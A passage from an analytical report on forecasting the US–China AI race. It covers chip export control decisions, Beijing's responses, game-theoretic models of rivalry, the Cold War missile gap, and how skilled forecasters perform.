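That gives a 27 percent chance of a change within six months and a 47 percent chance within twelve. These four companies are on the list because they changed, so the rate is too high for a typical developer. Adding Anthropic and DeepSeek, which made no such change in that time, lowers the estimates to 19 and 35 percent. The higher figures are a better starting point for Alibaba, which changed twice in 2026, but even the lower ones are probably too high for Anthropic, which has never published the weights of a Claude model.

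## Why are Washington's and Beijing's next moves hard to predict?

From April 2025 to November 2026, Washington made ten decisions about how many advanced chips could reach Chinese companies, directly or through other countries. That is about one every two months, whereas the four companies that changed their policy on open models each did so about once every 19 months. A six-month forecast therefore has to allow for roughly three decisions from Washington.

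The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these controls. In January 2025, at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the audit office that serves Congress. The table starts with the Trump administration's first big decision after that.

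| Date | American decision | Direction | Stated reason | Months since the last | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | The chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer | 3 | No |
| 13 May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped | Looser | It would stifle American innovation | 1 | Yes, from press reports |
| 14 July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Looser | Keep Chinese developers on American technology | 2 | No |
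| 30 September 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries | Tighter | Listed companies were using them to evade controls | 2.5 | In outline |
| 10 November 2025 | Subsidiary rule suspended for a year | Looser | Trade truce with China | 1.5 | Only once the leaders had met |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales approved | Looser | American jobs and AI leadership | 1 | In outline |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 licences judged case by case | Looser | American AI leadership | 1 | Yes |
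| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter | The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule | 4.5 | Unclear |
| 14 July 2026 | Easier exports to the United Arab Emirates | Looser | Favourable treatment for the UAE | 1.5 | In outline |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Remote access was defeating the existing controls | 4 | In outline |

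Someone who expected each decision to go in the same direction as the last would have been right three times out of nine. Leaving out the UAE or adding smaller steps would change the count, but reversals would still be frequent.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, to stay within earlier American export limits. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the chip, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same day, according to an Nvidia filing, the government told the company that it would need export licences. Nvidia then took a multibillion-dollar charge on its stock of the chips, as Jin and colleagues note, which suggests that it didn't expect to sell them soon. Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had promised the licences. In August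 Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

Commerce announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in a press release, two days before companies had to comply. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, in November 2025 to decide whether that press release legally counted as a rule.

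The subsidiary rule was in force for about six weeks. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed a truce. Under it, the US suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended some of its new controls on rare earths.

Trump announced on social media in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed five weeks later. It replaced the agency's presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, have an American laboratory test the shipments, and send China at most half as many of each chip as they ship to US customers.

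By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. In the simple compute model, counting each chip as one H100, the approved number would have shortened the lag by about a month and a half, and the requested number by more than four months. But Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and by mid-November it had stopped them despite holding approvals.

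On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a clarification reminding exporters that they need licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Six weeks later, a final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. The decisions are consistent, since the first concerns Chinese buyers and the second a friendly government. But a forecaster asked in June whether chip policy was getting tougher would still have struggled to give an answer that held until August.

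### Why there is so little warning

Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but export controls are exempt. The H200 rule took effect on the day BIS published it. So did the November 2026 rule, whose comment period runs for two months afterwards.

One official sign of a coming rule is the White House budget office's public list of important rules that agencies have sent it for review. BIS submitted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported the withdrawal but couldn't explain it. Anyone who took the February submission as a sign that a rule was imminent was more than eight months too early.

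The department that issues a rule may not have written it. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and told Commerce to release it, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Officials also disagree about the policy itself. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described divisions within the administration over sales of Nvidia chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce was slow to restrict exports to one suspect company. Four days after the rule came out, he said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

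Congress can also press for policy changes. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators want the power to review licences for advanced chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Bills like these move slowly enough for forecasters to follow. The president can act faster, and company executives can speak to him directly, as Huang did when they met a few days before the H20 reversal.

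Even people who follow this for a living were unsure in the summer of 2026. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

### The rule on data centres abroad

For years the controls applied mainly to moving chips, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train models on hardware it wasn't allowed to import. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

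The law firm analysis Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 8-bit precision the threshold works out as

12,000,000 / 8 = 1.5 million trillion operations a second

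which is about 760 H100 chips, or less than 1 percent of Huawei's Horinger campus. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than five years, and one a tenth as large would take about six months. A company that stayed under the limit could serve customers or run small experiments but couldn't train a large frontier model in a useful time. Splitting the work between sites wouldn't help, since the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

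The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This exemption could matter a lot for Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such businesses and also train frontier models. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether ByteDance is using a cluster in Johor to recommend videos or to train the next Doubao model.

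Companies had generally anticipated some of the rule's final provisions but not others, according to Morrison Foerster's lawyers. When Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed new controls aimed at South-East Asia among several possible replacements, and said it was unclear when any might arrive. In July 2026 Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was urging Washington to cut Chinese developers off from American compute. By late August The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that officials were drafting such a rule.

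The date of the rule was harder to predict. Huang resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His resignation put Commerce under pressure to show it was acting. On 13 November, Beijing warned Washington not to respond with more controls, according to Political Wire's *China Warns Against New U.S. Export Controls On Chips* (2026). On 15 November, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that observers expected no big changes from that week's summit in Shenzhen. The rule came out the next day, as Trump left for Asia.

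Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology just before meeting Xi. The September 2025 subsidiary rule also fits this pattern, as it came a month before the two leaders met. Two cases are weak evidence, but forecasters can at least know the date of a scheduled summit in advance.

Even a forecaster who had predicted the whole text would have to guess how officials will use it. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) points out that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS could grant many of those licences or very few.

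Customers and landlords acted before the outcome was clear. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That 7 percent fall is what one would expect if Chinese tenants were leaving, although rental prices move for many reasons.

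### Beijing wants the chips and wants to stop needing them

Beijing has never fully chosen between faster AI progress and self-sufficiency in chips. Chinese developers would get better models sooner with Nvidia chips. But if they buy those chips freely, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose the customers whose orders would pay for better Chinese chips, and China stays dependent on a supply that Washington can stop.

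Beijing's behaviour since the H20 reversal shows the conflict between Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips and its wish to help Chinese chipmakers. Companies rushed to order the H20 in July 2025. On 31 July, 17 days after Washington promised the licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security flaws in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and in September they reportedly told the biggest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The stated reason was security, but helping Chinese chipmakers probably mattered at least as much.

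In January 2026, according to press reports, Chinese customs officials first said that H200 chips could not enter the country, but by the end of the month Beijing had conditionally approved a first batch for a few large companies. Observers who expected China to eagerly buy any strong chip that Washington allowed it to have were wrong about the H20 and only partly right about the H200.

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. If he is right, the conflict between Beijing's aims will last beyond the next six to twelve months, and Beijing could shift towards either aim in that time. A shortage of memory for Huawei's chips would be a reason to let in more Nvidia chips, while a new American restriction would be a reason to favour Huawei.

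China's decisions are also harder to observe. Washington publishes its rules, with numbers and dates, but Chinese regulators often instruct companies privately, and outsiders learn of the instructions through leaks. A shipment needs permission from both governments, so it is less likely than either permission alone. If each government had an even chance of allowing H200 sales next June, and the decisions were independent, the chance that both would allow them would be one in four.

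### What the leaders said in the autumn

In September 2026 the two governments also began to talk about AI's dangers, though Trump had seemed an unlikely partner. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Less than two weeks later Xi visited the United States, and the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

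On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new name but didn't change the legal definition (the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

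Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, for the third time that year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in November 2024, but only about nuclear weapons.

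In the latest step, on 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It also said that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Is it binding? |
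|---|---|---|
| Late September | US–China channel on AI safety | No, a political agreement |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No, voluntary commitments |
| 29 September | Order to say "super intelligence" | Yes, for federal agencies, but only on wording |
| 16 November | Rule on data centres abroad | Yes, in force since 19 November |
| 19 November | Humans in military AI decisions | No, a political agreement |
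| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors and standards | No, a timetable for the Accord |

Within ten weeks, Trump's statements moved from dismissal to concern and partly back, but none of them imposed a new binding duty on American developers. In early September, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that Washington would adopt no binding AI safety rule by December, but would have struggled to predict the president's next remark. The autumn's binding decision was about chips, and it came in the same week as the friendliest pictures.

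The voluntary steps could still slightly affect the measured lag. If outside audits delayed every American release by a month while Chinese developers kept to their schedules, the measured lag would shrink by a month without any change in what either side could build.

Beijing's official threats were no better a guide than Trump's remarks. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that on 17 November the commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if Washington persisted with its new rule. About a week later, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and that Xi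 wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. The congress, one of the few fixed dates in this part of the forecast, makes a major Chinese escalation before then somewhat less likely.

### How long a rule takes to reach a model

A change in chip sales takes at least seven months to show up in a finished model, assuming, as before, that a chip takes four months to install and a training run takes three. A ban on renting works faster because the chips are already running and the tenant can lose access the day the ban takes effect.

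| Decision | When compute changes | First finished model trained entirely afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| H200 licences granted by 11 May 2026 | September 2026 at the earliest | December 2026 |
| No new chips from 19 November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| No unlicensed renting after 17 February 2027 | At once | May 2027 |

In the second row, chips that customers received just before the rule keep coming into use until March, so the compute available to Chinese tenants could keep growing for four months after Washington cut off new supplies. Testing and further training after the main run would make every date in the last column later.

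The first row means that H200s sold under the January 2026 licensing policy can't have helped Kimi K3, which came out in July. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips before they could have contributed to a finished model, so the sales ended before anyone could see how Washington's looser policy affected the race.

Suppose a developer plans major releases in January and July 2027 and loses half its compute in mid-February. It finished most of the training for the January model in 2026, so the loss hardly affects that release. The main training run for the July model would begin in April. With half the chips, the run takes six months instead of three, and the model comes out in October. If the developer keeps to July and trains on half the compute, its system would be about three months behind where it would have been, according to the simple model of the lag. It could fall further behind because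 it also has fewer chips for experiments from February on.

The delay depends on how much compute the developer loses. If it rents only a tenth of its chips abroad, the same calculation gives a delay of about two weeks. Companies don't publish that share. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its releases if it loses all its overseas capacity.

For a forecaster in early December 2026, this delay removes some of the uncertainty. Almost no decision that Washington or Beijing makes from now on about new chips can affect a model released before July 2027, though decisions about rented chips can affect models released from about April. Models released later in 2027 are much more exposed to both kinds of decision, so policy alone makes a twelve-month forecast riskier than a six-month one. The main exception to the delay is an order that acts directly on a model, such as Washington's June directive,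 which took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market the same day.

### Have the controls held China back?

The best evidence that American chip export controls have held Chinese developers back is how hard those developers work to get round them. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. McGuire argues there that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, and that K3 is too large to run without advanced chips, nearly all of which are American. Companies wouldn't accept the cost and legal risk of foreign or smuggled chips if Chinese ones were nearly as good.

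However, China's position improved while the controls got stricter. According to Chow, some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and it has since shrunk to months. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024, yet Epoch's estimate of China's lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and did not steadily increase. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies had barely begun to build chatbots in 2022 and would have caught up quickly with or without controls.

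The controls may also have led Chinese researchers to methods that need fewer chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 China's AI research shifted, relative to America's, towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. The timing fits, but they can't show that the controls caused the shift.

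Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, which is a problem for both sides of this argument. The simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With today's sevenfold gap in compute, it predicts a lag of about nine months. If Chinese companies would have narrowed the gap to twofold without controls, the lag would have been about three months, so the controls added five or six months. But American companies also spend far more, so a large gap might have existed anyway. If that gap would have been fivefold, the controls added only a month and a half.

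A figure nearer the lower end seems more likely for the period up to 2026. Chinese developers could rent the chips they couldn't import, smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's compute, and Beijing turned away some chips Washington was willing to sell. Because developers could get around the controls, the record since 2022 is also a poor guide to what strict enforcement would do. If BIS refuses most of the licences due by 17 February, the Chinese models of late 2027 will be the first from developers who had lost most of their rented American chips.

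## Does rivalry itself limit what can be forecast?

Rivalry makes some decisions hard to forecast, even for someone who knows exactly what both sides want. Washington's next chip rule, for example, depends partly on what Beijing does, and Beijing's response depends on the rule. If Beijing could reliably predict the rule, it would prepare for it, and Washington might then prefer a different one. The computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus next summer is easier to forecast because it depends on buildings already under construction.

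### A game that never settles

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can make the problem precise. Suppose the United States can tighten or relax its limits on chip sales to China, while China can rely on imported chips or force its companies to use domestic ones. The table gives invented payoffs, first for the United States and then for China. Higher numbers are better.

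| | Beijing relies on imports | Beijing forces domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Washington relaxes | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

Washington does best by cutting off a China that depends on imports. If China has already stopped importing, tightening only costs American companies sales.

In every outcome, one side could do better by changing its choice. If Washington tightens while Beijing relies on imports, Beijing gets 0 and could get 2 by switching to domestic chips. Washington would then get 0 and could get 2 by relaxing. That would leave Beijing with 1, and it could get 3 by importing again. Washington would then get 1 and could get 3 by tightening, which would return both sides to where they started.

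Since no pair of fixed choices lasts, each side does best by being unpredictable. If Washington tightens with probability p, Beijing expects 3(1 − p) from importing and 2p + (1 − p) from domestic chips. If one of these were higher, Beijing would always choose it and Washington could exploit that. They are equal when

3 − 3p = 1 + p, so p = 1/2

If Beijing imports with probability q, Washington's two options are equally good when

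3q = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/2

These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. A forecaster who knows every payoff still has only a 50 percent chance of predicting each government's choice and a 25 percent chance of predicting both.

Learning more about one side's motives can even mislead an analyst. Suppose Washington starts to care more about cutting off Chinese imports, so that its payoff of 3 rises to 5. In the new equilibrium Washington still tightens half the time, not more often as the analyst would naturally predict, because that probability depends on Beijing's payoffs. Beijing's chance of importing falls to one third instead.

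The toy game leaves out a lot, including Nvidia, Congress and Chinese companies that want American chips whatever Beijing prefers. It also assumes that both governments choose at the same time. If Washington had to announce a policy first and stick to it, it would loosen the rules, because tightening them would lead Beijing to choose domestic chips and leave Washington with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Beijing would then import, so the same payoffs would produce a completely predictable result. Real officials also don't choose at random. Of the ten American decisions from April 2025 to November 2026, four tightened the rules and six loosened them. Coin tosses could easily produce that split, but many other explanations also fit it.

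Some rivalries are easy to predict. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If that view were right, it would be easy to forecast that both sides would race. Rivalry limits forecasting most when each side wants to do what the other doesn't expect. That is somewhat true of chip policy, but much less true of the decision to keep building better models.

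### Races with a leader and a follower

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models how two companies racing for a patent behave when one is ahead. Each needs a fixed number of steps to reach the patent. In each period a company can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only when the period ends.

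A follower two steps behind gives up, and the leader then continues at the slower, cheaper pace. Two companies level near the finish both sprint. When the follower is one step behind, it can catch up only if the leader takes a single step, so each company is at a disadvantage if the other can predict its move.

For example, suppose the patent is worth $100 million, and a firm can take one step for $8 million or sprint two steps for $20 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. In equilibrium, the follower gives up 76 percent of the time and sprints 24 percent, while the leader takes one step 40 percent of the time and sprints 60 percent. The follower draws level only when it sprints and the leader doesn't, which happens about 10 percent of the time, and it wins half of those ties. The leader therefore wins 95 percent of such races, although its next move is hard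 to predict. Similarly, in 2026 it has been much easier to predict that the United States would stay ahead of China than what either government would decide.

The follower keeps competing because it learns of its rival's progress with a delay. If the companies could observe each other twice as often, the follower would give up at half the gap. If they could observe each other instantly, even a tiny lead would make it quit. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that luck can keep a follower in the race when research has several stages, because a company that is behind may finish the first stage early and become the favourite.

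Chinese developers have stayed in the AI race despite being about half a year behind, partly because AI has no single prize. A second-best model can still earn money, and Beijing wants Chinese models whether or not they are the best. A follower could still overtake the leader through luck, such as a discovery on the scale of reasoning models, or through secrecy. Anthropic's staff used a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before outsiders heard of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that could agree to go slower. In its model, a longer delay between building a system and deploying it makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

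Knowing a rival's position can also change how carefully the leader behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success, and at an enmity of 1 the team considers that success as bad as a disaster.

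With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% |

When every team's ability is public, the leading team is only as safe as its lead allows. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if it is 0.8 ahead and 70 percent if it is 0.3 ahead. More information can increase the danger, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skipping precautions gives a large advantage.

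These percentages show why a forecaster needs to know what the leader believes about the gap as well as its actual size, though they aren't estimates of real danger. In July 2026, an American laboratory had more reason to hurry if it believed Kimi K3 was weeks behind rather than five months.

### Secrets and mysteries

Better intelligence can remove only some of this uncertainty. Britain's 2004 Butler Review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons distinguished secrets from mysteries (geopolitic.ro, 2024). A secret is a fact someone is hiding, so a spy, a leak or a satellite may reveal it. A mystery has no answer yet, often because nobody has made the relevant decision.

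The number of restricted Nvidia chips in China is secret. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. That would be roughly a million chips if all were H100s, which use about 1.4 kilowatts each with their servers, and it falls within Epoch's range for smuggled chips at the end of 2025. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. That ratio overstates the smuggling, because China counts goods by where they were made and many ordinary servers reach it legally through other countries. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data of this kind, but customs officers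 could in principle check the claim.

For part of November, it was unclear who would lead Nvidia. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reported on 10 November that early signs pointed to Jensen Huang keeping his job as chief executive. Huang resigned two days later. Nvidia's chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (Xinhua, 2026). A spy in the boardroom might have accurately reported an intention that the directors later dropped.

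Gregory Treverton, who helped manage the US government's joint intelligence estimates, points out in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that terrorists adapt to weaknesses in their target's defences, so the threat depends partly on the defender. Beijing's chip policy likewise depends partly on Washington's, so an analyst who studies only Beijing will miss some of its causes.

A mystery becomes a secret once someone makes a decision but doesn't announce it. The American rule on data centres abroad had reached that stage by August 2026, so journalists could learn of the draft a few months before publication. Most of the decisions relevant to a forecast a year ahead are still mysteries, so more spying won't help much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, so competition may also turn more of today's public facts into secrets.

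### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records how the official estimates changed:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers probable | Mid-1961 |
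| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | At the time |

The real number was four, according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*. The 1960 estimate was therefore at least 35 times too high.

People on both sides of the Cold War gained from inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force, which operated America's own long-range missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy used them in the 1960 presidential campaign. Greg Thielmann notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed.

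Until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. People compared that figure with the number America planned to build, which made the error worse.

Self-interest explains the differences between the estimates better than it explains the error they shared. The Army often thought the official numbers were too high, which suited a service competing with the Air Force for money. But the joint estimates, which the CIA's director oversaw, were far too high, and the CIA had no missile force to pay for. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". Its analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests and almost none about production. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some.

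In December 1957 the size of the Soviet ICBM force was also partly a mystery. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders decided only in 1958 to build few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better design, so even a perfect spy couldn't have learned the answer before then. Between 1958 and 1961 it was a secret, which aerial and satellite photographs helped reveal.

### Estimates from people with a stake

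Nvidia earns more if Washington lets it sell to China. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and within hours issued a statement that put China "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). A month later he called Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chips, Fortune (2025) reported. These statements can be reconciled, because the November ones were about the whole race and the later one was about chips. But all of them helped Nvidia, either by discouraging regulation at home or by praising its products. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) observed that self-interest, with billions of dollars at stake, had been an easy explanation for why Huang advocated sales to China.

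David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. A small gap supported his case for easing export rules so that other countries would buy American chips. But his estimate was only slightly below Epoch's seven-month average, so his policy aims were no reason to ignore it.

Anthropic used the same close race to argue for tighter chip controls. Energy suppliers also benefit from alarm about the race. Matt Lohstroh, a founder of the AI power company GigaEnergy, said it was "imperative the United States wins" in *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026). Companies that favor opposite policies can all gain from describing the race as close, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is close.

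State media can exaggerate by choosing a flattering measure, such as the 3 percent gap that the state-owned China Daily reported in October. However, Khrushchev's interests favored boasting, while Chinese interests are mixed. A company that looks strong attracts customers but may also face American restrictions.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In January 2026, Tang Jie suggested that the gap might be widening, even though Tang's company, Z.ai, sold shares to the public that month. But the remark could also have been a plea for more government help, so a forecaster still needs test results from people with no stake in the answer.

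### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the policy it depends on. Suppose a Chinese model has a 60 percent chance of matching the best American one by next December if nobody in Washington worries about it. Alarming forecasts make officials more likely to restrict chips, so publishing a probability x lowers the real chance to

0.6 − 0.4x

A forecaster who publishes 60 percent lowers the real chance to 36 percent. The only forecast x that stays correct once published satisfies x = 0.6 − 0.4x, which gives about 43 percent. The forecaster can't find that number without knowing how strongly officials will react.

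Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening if officials do nothing and a 30 percent chance if they act, and they act only when the published forecast is above 50 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or less is then too low, because officials do nothing and the chance stays at 60 percent. Any higher forecast is too high, because they act and the chance falls to 30 percent.

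A warning can look like a bad forecast if it prompts people to prevent what it predicted. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so a government that responds to a forecast of Chinese racing by racing itself may make China more likely to race. In the 1950s, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers helped lead the United States to expand its own fleet to more than 2,500.

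These effects probably matter little for forecasts of the best model over the next six months. A single forecast rarely changes what a government does, and a new limit on chip sales takes at least seven months to affect a finished model. The effects matter more for forecasts of policy itself, which can change in a day.

### What skilled forecasters can still do

Forecasting research is more encouraging than the toy game. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average political expert did little better than chance on long-range questions, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Results were better in a later tournament, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm funded from 2011 to 2015 and in which thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world affairs. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report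 that the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were about events 100 days away.

Many of those questions concerned governments that were reacting to each other, so rivalry did not reduce the forecasts to guesswork. But most of the questions closed within months, and beating chance is a low standard. Governments usually leave most things as they are, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will often beat chance too.

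Forecasting skill fades faster on some subjects than on others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined predictions up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Expertise seems more likely to help in forecasting power supplies and chip factories than in forecasting a president's next decision on chip sales.

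Real governments also give more clues than the players in the toy game. They hold summits on fixed dates, their officials leak, and their rules take months to write. If such clues justify a 70 percent forecast that Washington will tighten, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast. A justified forecast of 90 percent would lower the score to 0.09, but evidence that strong may exist only once officials have started writing the rule.

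## How can policy be planned when the outcome cannot be forecast?

Officials have to decide on chip licences, subsidies and offers to Beijing long before anyone can justify a forecast with 90 percent confidence. Each decision still depends on a forecast, usually an unstated one. Much of the American argument over China policy is between people who expect different futures, so it helps to ask what each side is predicting.

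### Four policies and their forecasts

Anthropic and Chris McGuire want Washington to keep the American lead by tightening controls on compute. Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip rules and curbed distillation, and China does not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems are spreading through poorer countries. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

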